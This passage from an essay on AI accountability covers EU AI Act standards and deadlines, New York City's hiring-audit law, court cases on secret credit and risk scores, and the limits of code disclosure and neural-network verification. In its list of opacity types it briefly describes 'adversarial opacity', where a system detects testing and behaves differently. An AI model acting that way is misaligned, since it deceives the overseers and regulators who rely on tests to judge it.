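1. The European Commission sends a request to two private standards organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC).
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft, with experts from the national standards bodies working towards consensus.
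3. The draft goes to enquiry, in which the national bodies collect public comments and vote.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
5. The Commission checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following a standard gives a presumption of conformity under the Act once the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal. Publication by CEN and CENELEC alone has no legal effect under the Act.

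Private organisations therefore decide much of what the Act will mean in practice. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the standard-setting process is. In November 2026 she asked it to ensure more transparency from the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for accountability because courts and regulators will often judge developers by these standards.

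### One standard by late 2026

By late 2026 only EN 18286, on quality management, had passed all these stages. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The table combines a list from the Luxembourg government, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, with CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the planned dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

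| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, with a reference in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
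| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision systems | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |

EN 18286 sets out how a developer should organise, document and control its work, and CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as "not specific to any sector". In late 2026 it was the only harmonised standard under the Act, and it checked roughly the same kind of thing as ISO/IEC 42001. The standards that would help someone judge a particular decision, such as those on logging and bias, were still drafts. One of these drafts deals only with computer vision, which suggests that even a general law needs separate tests for different techniques.

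According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

Several things seem to have slowed the work. The request came more than a year before the EU published the final Act, so JTC 21 began work on standards for a law that was still changing. National bodies also need time to reach consensus, and a 2025 briefing to the Council of the EU urged them to send high-quality comments and support newly appointed experts. Developing two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC might have saved time, but JTC 21 declined to do so in 2024, as the European Trade Union Confederation reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

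In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on a draft if its enquiry went well, and leaving any comments for the next version. They called this "an exceptional and temporary measure" (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Even if a national body spots a fault during the enquiry, developers may rely on the faulty text until JTC 21 revises it.

### How the Omnibus moved the deadlines

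Developers of high-risk systems for hiring and the other listed uses were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed this with an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, a delay of 12 months (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The Omnibus cites the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons.

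The postponement is easy to defend from a developer's side, because without standards each firm would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and each country might have judged that guess differently. But it also leaves people who apply for jobs in the meantime without the protection of the postponed rules.

For some of them, this will last longer than 16 months. If a developer lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. How long the exemption lasts will probably depend on whether authorities count retraining as a significant design change. If they do, an often retrained language model would lose the exemption quickly, while a points scorecard could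 keep it for a decade.

### One number for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, is much narrower. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators apply an 80% threshold to this ratio, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep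 using the tool, though it risks a lawsuit under other laws.

The ratio is easy to compute and compare, but it does not measure whether the tool chooses people who can do the job. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have an expected ratio of about 1. The ratio is also unstable in small samples. If a tool selects four of ten women and five of ten men, the ratio is 0.8, but selecting one more woman would make it 1.0 and one fewer would make it 0.6. The audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so they would miss the penalty that several language models put on candidates over 40. Equal selection rates are also only one of several fairness measures, and a model generally cannot satisfy them all at once when base rates differ between groups.

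Two auditors can also calculate different figures for the same tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems with data reliability and with which groups the audits include. They work for a firm that sells such audits, so they have experience of the problems but also a commercial interest in wider audit requirements.

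### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested the law from an applicant's position by having 155 students look for bias audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports 14 audits and 12 notices for a smaller group of 267 employers. On either count, only about one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

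The other nineteen did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit may use no such tool, may use one that the law does not cover, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general. Consumer Reports explains that a bad audit could help an applicant sue, so a lawyer might advise the employer that it is safer to publish nothing.

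Gerchick and colleagues (2025) knew of only 116 published audits by early November 2024. They had considerable trouble finding the audits and extracting the figures even though they were searching specifically for them, so an ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 cases of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one. The sample is too small to show how common violations are across the city, but the department missed most of the possible violations in it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller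 called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

According to the Comptroller's statement, as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. This is a serious weakness in a law that relies on disclosure, because employers that don't disclose are the hardest to find and the ones the law most needs to reach.

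### The employer decides whether the law applies

Much of the trouble with New York City's Local Law 144 comes from how it defines the tools it covers. A tool is covered only if it produces a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

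In the telephone interview, the recruiter sees only the rank, so the law would apply. Suppose the employer also gives her each applicant's CV and tells her to treat the rank as one factor among several, none more important than the CV. On the employer's reading, the law no longer applies, even if she still invites the first ten names every time. The software has not changed, and nobody outside the company can see how much weight she gives the rank. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, describes this loophole openly. As long as managers play the predominant role in a decision, the employer can say that the law does not cover it.

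The employer makes this judgement first and does not have to publish it or send it to anyone. In Bovens's terms, before a forum hears of the case, the actor decides whether there is anything to explain.

Other lawmakers have tried to close the gap. The EU's draft guidelines say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. Colorado's new law also covers some systems whose output a person reviews. New York state legislators have proposed bills that would let applicants sue employers and the makers of the tools. A rule based on a system's purpose seems much easier to enforce than one based on how much weight a recruiter gave its output, because an inspector can find the purpose in the developer's sales material.

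### General standards or sector standards

Supporters' first argument for general standards is that they cover systems used in many sectors. The same language model may write advertisements and grade job interviews, and a speech recogniser may be used wherever there are telephones. Each sector regulator would see only one use of such a system, or none. A general standard also lets buyers compare suppliers and saves developers from learning new terms for every customer.

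The usual reply is that general standards make firms' paperwork comparable without making their systems any more alike, so two certified firms may have very different error rates. The law firm ZwillGen adds in *Where AI & Privacy Intersect* (2026) that the supplier of a tool usually cannot know how much weight a deployer's staff give its output, so even a good test before sale leaves out part of the decision.

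Sector standards do better on this point because a specialist regulator knows what counts as a mistake. Somebody can check later whether a scan missed a tumour or a borrower failed to repay a loan. This advantage shrinks in sectors where people don't agree on the right answer. An employer can find out whether the people it hired did well, but not whether the people it rejected would have done better, and no test can confirm "good communication" the way a biopsy can confirm a tumour. Sector rules also reflect the regulator's purpose, so banking rules mainly protect banks.

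The EU is now mixing the two. The Omnibus moves AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the machinery rules, which must include equivalent requirements by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may lift particular duties where sector law already gives the same protection, and it is to request standards that combine both sets of rules. The Omnibus also classifies the bodies that inspect high-risk systems both by product and by the type of AI inside it, so a body with expertise in medical devices must also show that it understands the AI technique they use.

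This mixture seems the most sensible approach, provided that each layer is used for what it suits. Records, named responsibilities and a duty to disclose make sense for nearly any system that helps make decisions about people. People who know the particular use have to set error rates and thresholds, and nobody has yet written a set for hiring that covers the whole telephone interview.

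## What may be kept secret from the person judged

Even a good standard for hiring software would help a rejected applicant only if somebody could check her result against it. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm classified them. A company or a state may keep the algorithm secret on purpose. The people affected may lack the technical training to read it. Or the model may have learned from so much data, and contain so many weights, that reading it explains little even to an expert.

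All three could occur in the telephone interview. The maker of the ranking model may refuse to reveal its two weights, the recruiter may not know what a weight is, and the language tool has too many weights for anyone to read.

Rost adapts Burrell's idea to the institutions that oversee AI and arrives at six forms of opacity:

- Proprietary opacity is Burrell's deliberate secrecy.
- Complexity opacity arises when a regulator has more to review than it can manage.
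- Regulatory opacity arises when standards bodies turn a legal term such as "fairness" into a technical specification and part of its meaning gets lost.
- Epistemic opacity means that no method of checking exists. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but nobody can count what an AI model is able to do.
- Adversarial opacity occurs when a system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.
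- Self-referential opacity occurs when a company writes, runs and judges its own tests.

Rost thinks that forced disclosure fully solves only proprietary opacity. His list suits the oversight of the most advanced models. Burrell's seems more useful for someone who has been turned down for a loan, because it treats lack of training as a separate problem, whereas Rost divides it between complexity and epistemic opacity. Even if a company discloses its whole formula, the applicant may not understand it.

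Deliberate secrecy is the obstacle courts can do most about, because a judge can order a company to disclose what it is withholding, but courts have been reluctant to do so.

### Secret scores in American courts

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis*, pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison for six years. Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer treated the calculation as a trade secret, and that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him.

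The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. As Rost describes, the court could not verify the method, so it required written warnings about the tool's limitations and barred judges from letting a score determine a sentence. These safeguards are weak, because a model can give correct answers the wrong weight, and a judge who reads the warning still does not know how far to discount the score.

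*Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017) went better for the people judged. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its code secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and their union sued.

A federal court threw out some of the union's claims but allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial. The court reasoned that a typing error or a bug could make a score wrong, and that a teacher without the code and data could not find out. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. No court decided whether the scores were accurate. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

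Neither court ordered the trade secrets to be disclosed. The secrecy disadvantaged the defendant in Wisconsin and would have disadvantaged the public employer in Houston. One explanation for the difference is that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the decision, while a teacher could lose a job mainly because of a score. The defendant and the teachers both relied on the constitutional right to due process, which binds the state, so an applicant rejected by a private firm cannot use it against the firm.

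### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR binds private firms. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a contract or the person's consent allows a firm to make such a decision, she can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

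Credit scoring exposed a gap in these rules. A credit agency can argue that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank cannot explain a score that it bought. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes such a case against SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. In July 2018 somebody applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank read this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. It told the applicant what kinds of data it generally uses but would not reveal how it had calculated the score.

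In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it (the wording in Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would be left without protection, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank would not know how the score was produced. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor if a recruiter follows its ranking without looking further.

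### Ten euros a month

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much an agency has to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month. The operator had refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The agency added nothing, yet Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, considered that the agency had complied.

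CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what she would need. He listed her personal data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers.

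The Court of Justice held that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation is mainly meant to let her contest the decision, so she has to be able to understand it. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is therefore not enough, and an agency cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

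In the telephone interview, the applicant's total was 5.7 and she needed more than 6.5. The employer could tell her that a wording score of 7.2 would have got her an interview, because her total would then have been 0.7 × 7.2 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.54. She would then know to look at the wording. Another part of Article 15 lets her see the data and check that they are correct, so she could ask for the transcript and find the misheard words.

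The court ruled that an agency claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would endanger a business secret. The court held that EU law does not allow this, because a regulator or court has to weigh each case separately.

### What courts have done with the ruling

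Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association within two weeks. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably no longer be enough, and that agencies could face fines.

In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court rejected a credit agency's trade-secret claim because the agency had never specified what was secret or handed it over, despite repeated requests. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), the agency had also denied making automated decisions, but it emerged during the case that the agency had sent companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018. In another Austrian decision, published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025), a credit agency got four weeks to explain which data and statistical principles produced a score,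 and how much each input mattered.

A German regional court set the most exact disclosure requirement. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerned a woman who had been refused small consumer loans by one bank after another. The court ordered the credit agency to state, for each item of data it had used, what her score would have been without that item. It also awarded her 3,000 euros in damages.

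Applied to the telephone interview, with a missing item counted as zero, the test gives this result:

| | Total |
|---|---|
| All data | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7 |
| Without the wording score | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Without the years of experience | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 |

Leaving out one item at a time can mislead. Suppose a credit model gives everyone with a missed payment a score of 60, and a customer with two missed payments would score 90 without them. If the agency leaves out either missed payment, the score stays at 60, so neither seems to matter. To address this, the Bayreuth court requires the agency to group similar items that make no difference individually and report the score without the whole group.

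In November 2025 the SCHUFA case returned to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which had referred it to the EU's Court of Justice. PPC Land reports that the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on the applicant's score and explain how changes in them would alter the score, but may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The ruling was open to appeal.

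German courts have ruled inconsistently. Some other judgments published in 2025 let a credit agency refuse to reveal its calculation and weights because they were trade secrets.

Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can ask for an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a bad score could have led it to automatically refuse to let him pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court thought that this possibility entitled him to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that any particular decision had affected him.

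The Bayreuth court also asked about actual refusals, going through the list of enquiries with the woman one by one. But once she had shown that a bank had refused her, the court presumed that the bank had relied heavily on the score it paid for, unless the agency could prove otherwise. This seems the fairer way to divide the burden of proof, because a customer usually knows that a company turned her down, but only the company and the agency know why.

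### What a rejected person can now demand

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The Omnibus postponed the rules for those systems to 2 December 2027, so a rejected job applicant probably cannot rely on this right before then.

In the United States, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences such a decision, except for software it lists as excluded.

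| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with significant effects, including scores on which others draw strongly | Those based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, if they have significant effects | Consequential decisions in which the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome |
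| What the person gets | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | A plain description of the decision and the system's role, with more details on request |
| Does she have to ask? | Yes, for an individual explanation | Yes | Not for the basic description, which is due within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Trade secrets | A regulator or court weighs them | No separate rule, but other laws may restrict the right | The deployer may withhold them but must tell her so |

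Colorado's approach has an advantage for someone who doesn't know that software was involved. The deployer has to give notice before using the system and write to her after a refusal. The wider definition also makes it harder to escape the rules by having a recruiter glance at the rank. On request, she can learn the system's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of data used, as far as the developer has passed this on. She may also ask to correct wrong data, but not scores or predictions. She can ask for a human to review the decision, but the deployer has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

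The bill is weaker on reasons. It does not expressly require the deployer to tell her which factors counted most against her or what would have changed the result. A human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors, but even the reviewer has no right to the source code, model weights or other trade secrets. The Court of Justice requires a court or regulator to examine trade secret claims, but the bill provides no procedure for this. The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by January 2027, and these rules could fill some of the gaps.

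Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before he takes action. For the 2026–27 budget year, half of which falls before the law applies, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work and assumed it would require 0.4 of a full-time post. A rejected applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, but the new law does not let her sue over a missing explanation.

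### The case for keeping the algorithm secret

Companies defend secrecy mainly by citing their investment. SCHUFA told the Hessian regulator that revealing its weights would give away an advantage built up over decades of statistical analysis. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A competitor who could copy a scoring formula would save the cost of developing it.

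The usual reply, that a person needs the reasons for her own result and not the formula, works less well for simple models than the Wiesbaden court's compromise suggests, because the reasons can reveal the formula. In the telephone interview, leaving out five years of experience lowers the total by 1.5, so the weight must be 1.5/5 = 0.3. Leaving out a wording score of 6 lowers it by 4.2, so that weight must be 0.7, and one accurate explanation has revealed the whole model. For a model with hundreds of factors, rivals would need to collect many explanations, and if the factors interact they might still get only an approximation. A firm with a simple model therefore has a stronger argument that explanations will expose it, although its formula is probably also easier for a competitor to develop independently.

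SCHUFA undermined its own argument for secrecy in April 2025, when it announced a new score with twelve published criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, so that people could add up their own points. The Wiesbaden judges found no remaining legitimate interest in secrecy that outweighed the applicant's interest. However, a small vendor whose main asset is its model may have more to lose from disclosure. SCHUFA also holds data on 67.9 million people, which a rival cannot copy from a points table.

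Another argument for secrecy is that people will game a system they understand, though how serious this is depends on the factor. Someone who pays her bills on time to improve her credit score has become a better borrower. But the agency in the Bayreuth case also lowers scores for frequent changes of address, and a person could avoid this by not registering a move, which would not make her more likely to repay. In credit scoring, the case for secrecy is strongest for such indirect signs of risk, which are also the hardest to justify to the person they count against. The case is clearer in fraud detection, and Colorado's bill exempts disclosures that would compromise fraud prevention programmes required by law.

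Secrecy can also protect other people's privacy. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would have helped CK check the agency's answers, but it came from other customers' credit assessments. Removing names helps, though a few details such as an address and a date of birth can still identify somebody.

Disclosing information only to a court or regulator largely answers all three arguments. Competitors and fraudsters learn nothing, the GDPR binds regulators' staff to professional secrecy, and a judge can test whether a claimed secret is real. Cryptographic proofs may eventually let a company prove some facts about a model without showing the model even to the judge.

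But CK cannot point out a mistake in something that only a judge has seen. She depends on the official to understand the model and ask the right questions, and officials have been easy to satisfy. Vienna's city council accepted an explanation that did not match the refusal, and in 2020 the Hessian regulator accepted SCHUFA's general description. The process is also slow. The applicant in the SCHUFA case first asked for detailed reasons in August 2018. The Wiesbaden court ruled for the applicant more than seven years later, and left the regulator to choose how to make SCHUFA comply.

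## What reading the algorithm can and cannot show

Suppose a court overrules every claim to secrecy, and the person who was refused gets the code, the weights and her own data, with an expert to help her read them. How much they can find out depends mostly on the kind of system, and some of what she wants to know is not in the algorithm.

### A scorecard for one loan applicant

Take an invented points scorecard for small loans. The bank lends to anyone who gets at least 6 of the 10 points.

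| Fact | Points available | The applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid every bill on time in the past year | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Earns at least 2,000 euros a month | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Has had the same job for two years | 2 | No, 14 months | 0 |
| Lives in a postcode area with few unpaid loans | 2 | No | 0 |
| Has moved at most once in three years | 1 | No, twice | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 5 |

She is one point short, and any one of the three missing facts would have got her the loan. If the bank has counted a move that never happened, she can see at once that the bank refused her the loan because of that mistake.

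The expert can also work out how the scorecard treats everybody else. Five yes-or-no facts allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, of which 13 lead to a loan. Someone who has paid a bill late can still borrow, but only with all three two-point facts. The four facts other than postcode have 16 combinations, and in five of them the postcode decides the outcome. Her combination is one of the five, since a different postcode would have given her 7 points.

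The table doesn't show whether people in her postcode area really repay less often, or whether that would be a good enough reason to refuse her. It also doesn't prove that the bank used this scorecard on the day she applied.

### The same question with millions of weights

If the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural classifier that has ten million weights, the expert can still see which facts go in, and he can rerun her application with one fact changed to see the result. But he can no longer list all the cases, and reading the weights at one per second would take him nearly four months without a break.

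He would also learn little from reading them, because a rule is spread over many weights. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network as an example. It has one input, two nodes in the middle and one output. Each middle node applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With weights of 1 and −1 on each side, the network computes:

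output = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*)

For *x* = 3 this gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for *x* = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3. The network just copies its input, but a reader has to work through both cases to notice.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice from systems that nobody could understand even in principle. They accept that a small trained model may be transparent, but think nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. They add that a developer may retrain a model before reviewers have finished reviewing the previous version.

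Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues on the contrary that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. The two views are closer than they sound. A bank can know what its classifier is for, what data it learned from and how often it makes mistakes, and still be unable to trace why one applicant got a score of 0.9. A regulator could reasonably hold the bank to account for the first three, but the applicant wants to know the reason for the score.

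### Why source code is neither sufficient nor necessary

Campaigners for transparency often ask for source code, the instructions that programmers write. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing this code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process was fair.

Part of the argument is that even experts misread code. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error that went unnoticed for two years in code anyone could read. Commercial tools designed to find such errors also missed it, because its structure was slightly unusual.

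The code for a trained model shows how the system learns, but not what it learned. The code of the ranking model in the telephone interview might contain little more than an instruction to multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The weights themselves, 0.7 and 0.3, would be in a separate file. A program's behaviour can also depend on the time of day or the version of other software it uses. Some systems adjust their rules after every decision, so any disclosed version is already out of date.

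A reader also cannot tell from the code whether the organisation used it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lottery in which a program assigns everyone a random number and the lowest numbers win. Even if the code is fair, an official could run it a thousand times in a few minutes and keep a run in which a friend wins. That result would be as consistent with the code as any other.

They argue that outsiders do not need to see the code, because an organisation can use cryptography to prove particular facts about a program while keeping it secret, and outsiders can test the program without seeing inside it. They still think testers do better with the code, because they can see where the program treats some inputs as special cases and so know what to try.

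The claim that code is unnecessary seems right when someone has already said which property matters, such as that the bank applied the same rule to everyone. A proof helps less when a person suspects that something went wrong but doesn't know what, because they can't ask for a proof about a problem they haven't thought of.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objects that technical tools cannot guarantee a system is free of bias, because the causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. If a firm used to favour people who talk like its managers, a ranking model trained on its past choices will favour them too, and a proof that the program ran correctly will show only that it did so consistently. Kroll and colleagues concede much of this, saying that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy.

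### What no checking program can do

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a program that can read any other program and always report correctly whether it discriminates. The same limit applies to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others lack it.

The proof builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no algorithm can tell for every program and input whether the program will ever finish. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program rejects at least one applicant. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X and then, if X finishes, rejects an applicant. Checking whether the new program rejects anyone would therefore reveal whether X finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every X.

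Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. Checking all 32 combinations of the loan scorecard was such a proof. Kroll and colleagues describe verified aviation software and entire verified operating systems, although programmers usually have to design for verification from the start. A company that says its system cannot be verified because of Rice's theorem is therefore misusing the theorem. A neural classifier of fixed size always finishes running, and checking one is difficult mainly because of the computation required.

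### How large a network can be verified

Each ReLU node in a network either passes its number on or outputs zero. If the expert fixes each node in one of these two states, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input in a given range breaks a rule. But *n* nodes can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For 300 nodes, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

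Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. If someone has an input that breaks a rule, they can confirm the violation quickly, but no known method is quick in every case at finding such an input or ruling one out. Their method, Reluplex, saves time by splitting a node into its two cases only when necessary. They used it on 45 networks of 300 nodes each, from a prototype system that warns drones of collisions. Among other things, they proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

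Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest network in that year's competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The questions about it concerned small changes to the pixels of selected pictures, so even a successful proof would cover only one picture and slight variations of it.

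The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the rest. These figures depend on which problems the participants chose. In a separate run on six image classifiers, the same tool ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. For one of the classifiers, the figure was 14%.

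A court should also be careful with a certificate from such a tool. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that others can check.

For a credit or hiring model with a few dozen inputs, verification could answer some useful questions, such as whether two applicants who differ only in sex can ever get different results. But someone has to phrase the question that precisely, because verification cannot answer one as vague as "is this model fair?"

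Text is much harder. The competition includes a sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights, meant for safety checks on chatbots. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only what the small classifier does with those numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further, with a method that tries to certify that a model's next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. The model was GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, released by OpenAI in 2019. At one size of change, the method succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. A smaller safety margin would have raised this to 54%, but some of the certificates would have been false. The certificates also cover only tiny numerical changes, not the changes in wording that matter to a job applicant, such as replacing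 "I led" with "I helped to lead".

It is impossible to check a language model on every possible text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier with access only to inputs and outputs may have to try all of them. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. Proofs about language models therefore need a narrower set of inputs that can be described by a rule.

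### Dividing a score among its inputs

Most organisations that explain a complex model use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score. The best-known version adapts the economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a joint profit among partners.

Suppose that a model puts a loan applicant's risk of not repaying at 0.9. It uses two features, her income and her postcode. With neither, the score would be 0.3. With income alone it would be 0.5, and with postcode alone 0.4. How much each feature adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

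| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Postcode first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two shares add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.3 and 0.9. Twenty features can be ordered in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, so software normally estimates the averages.

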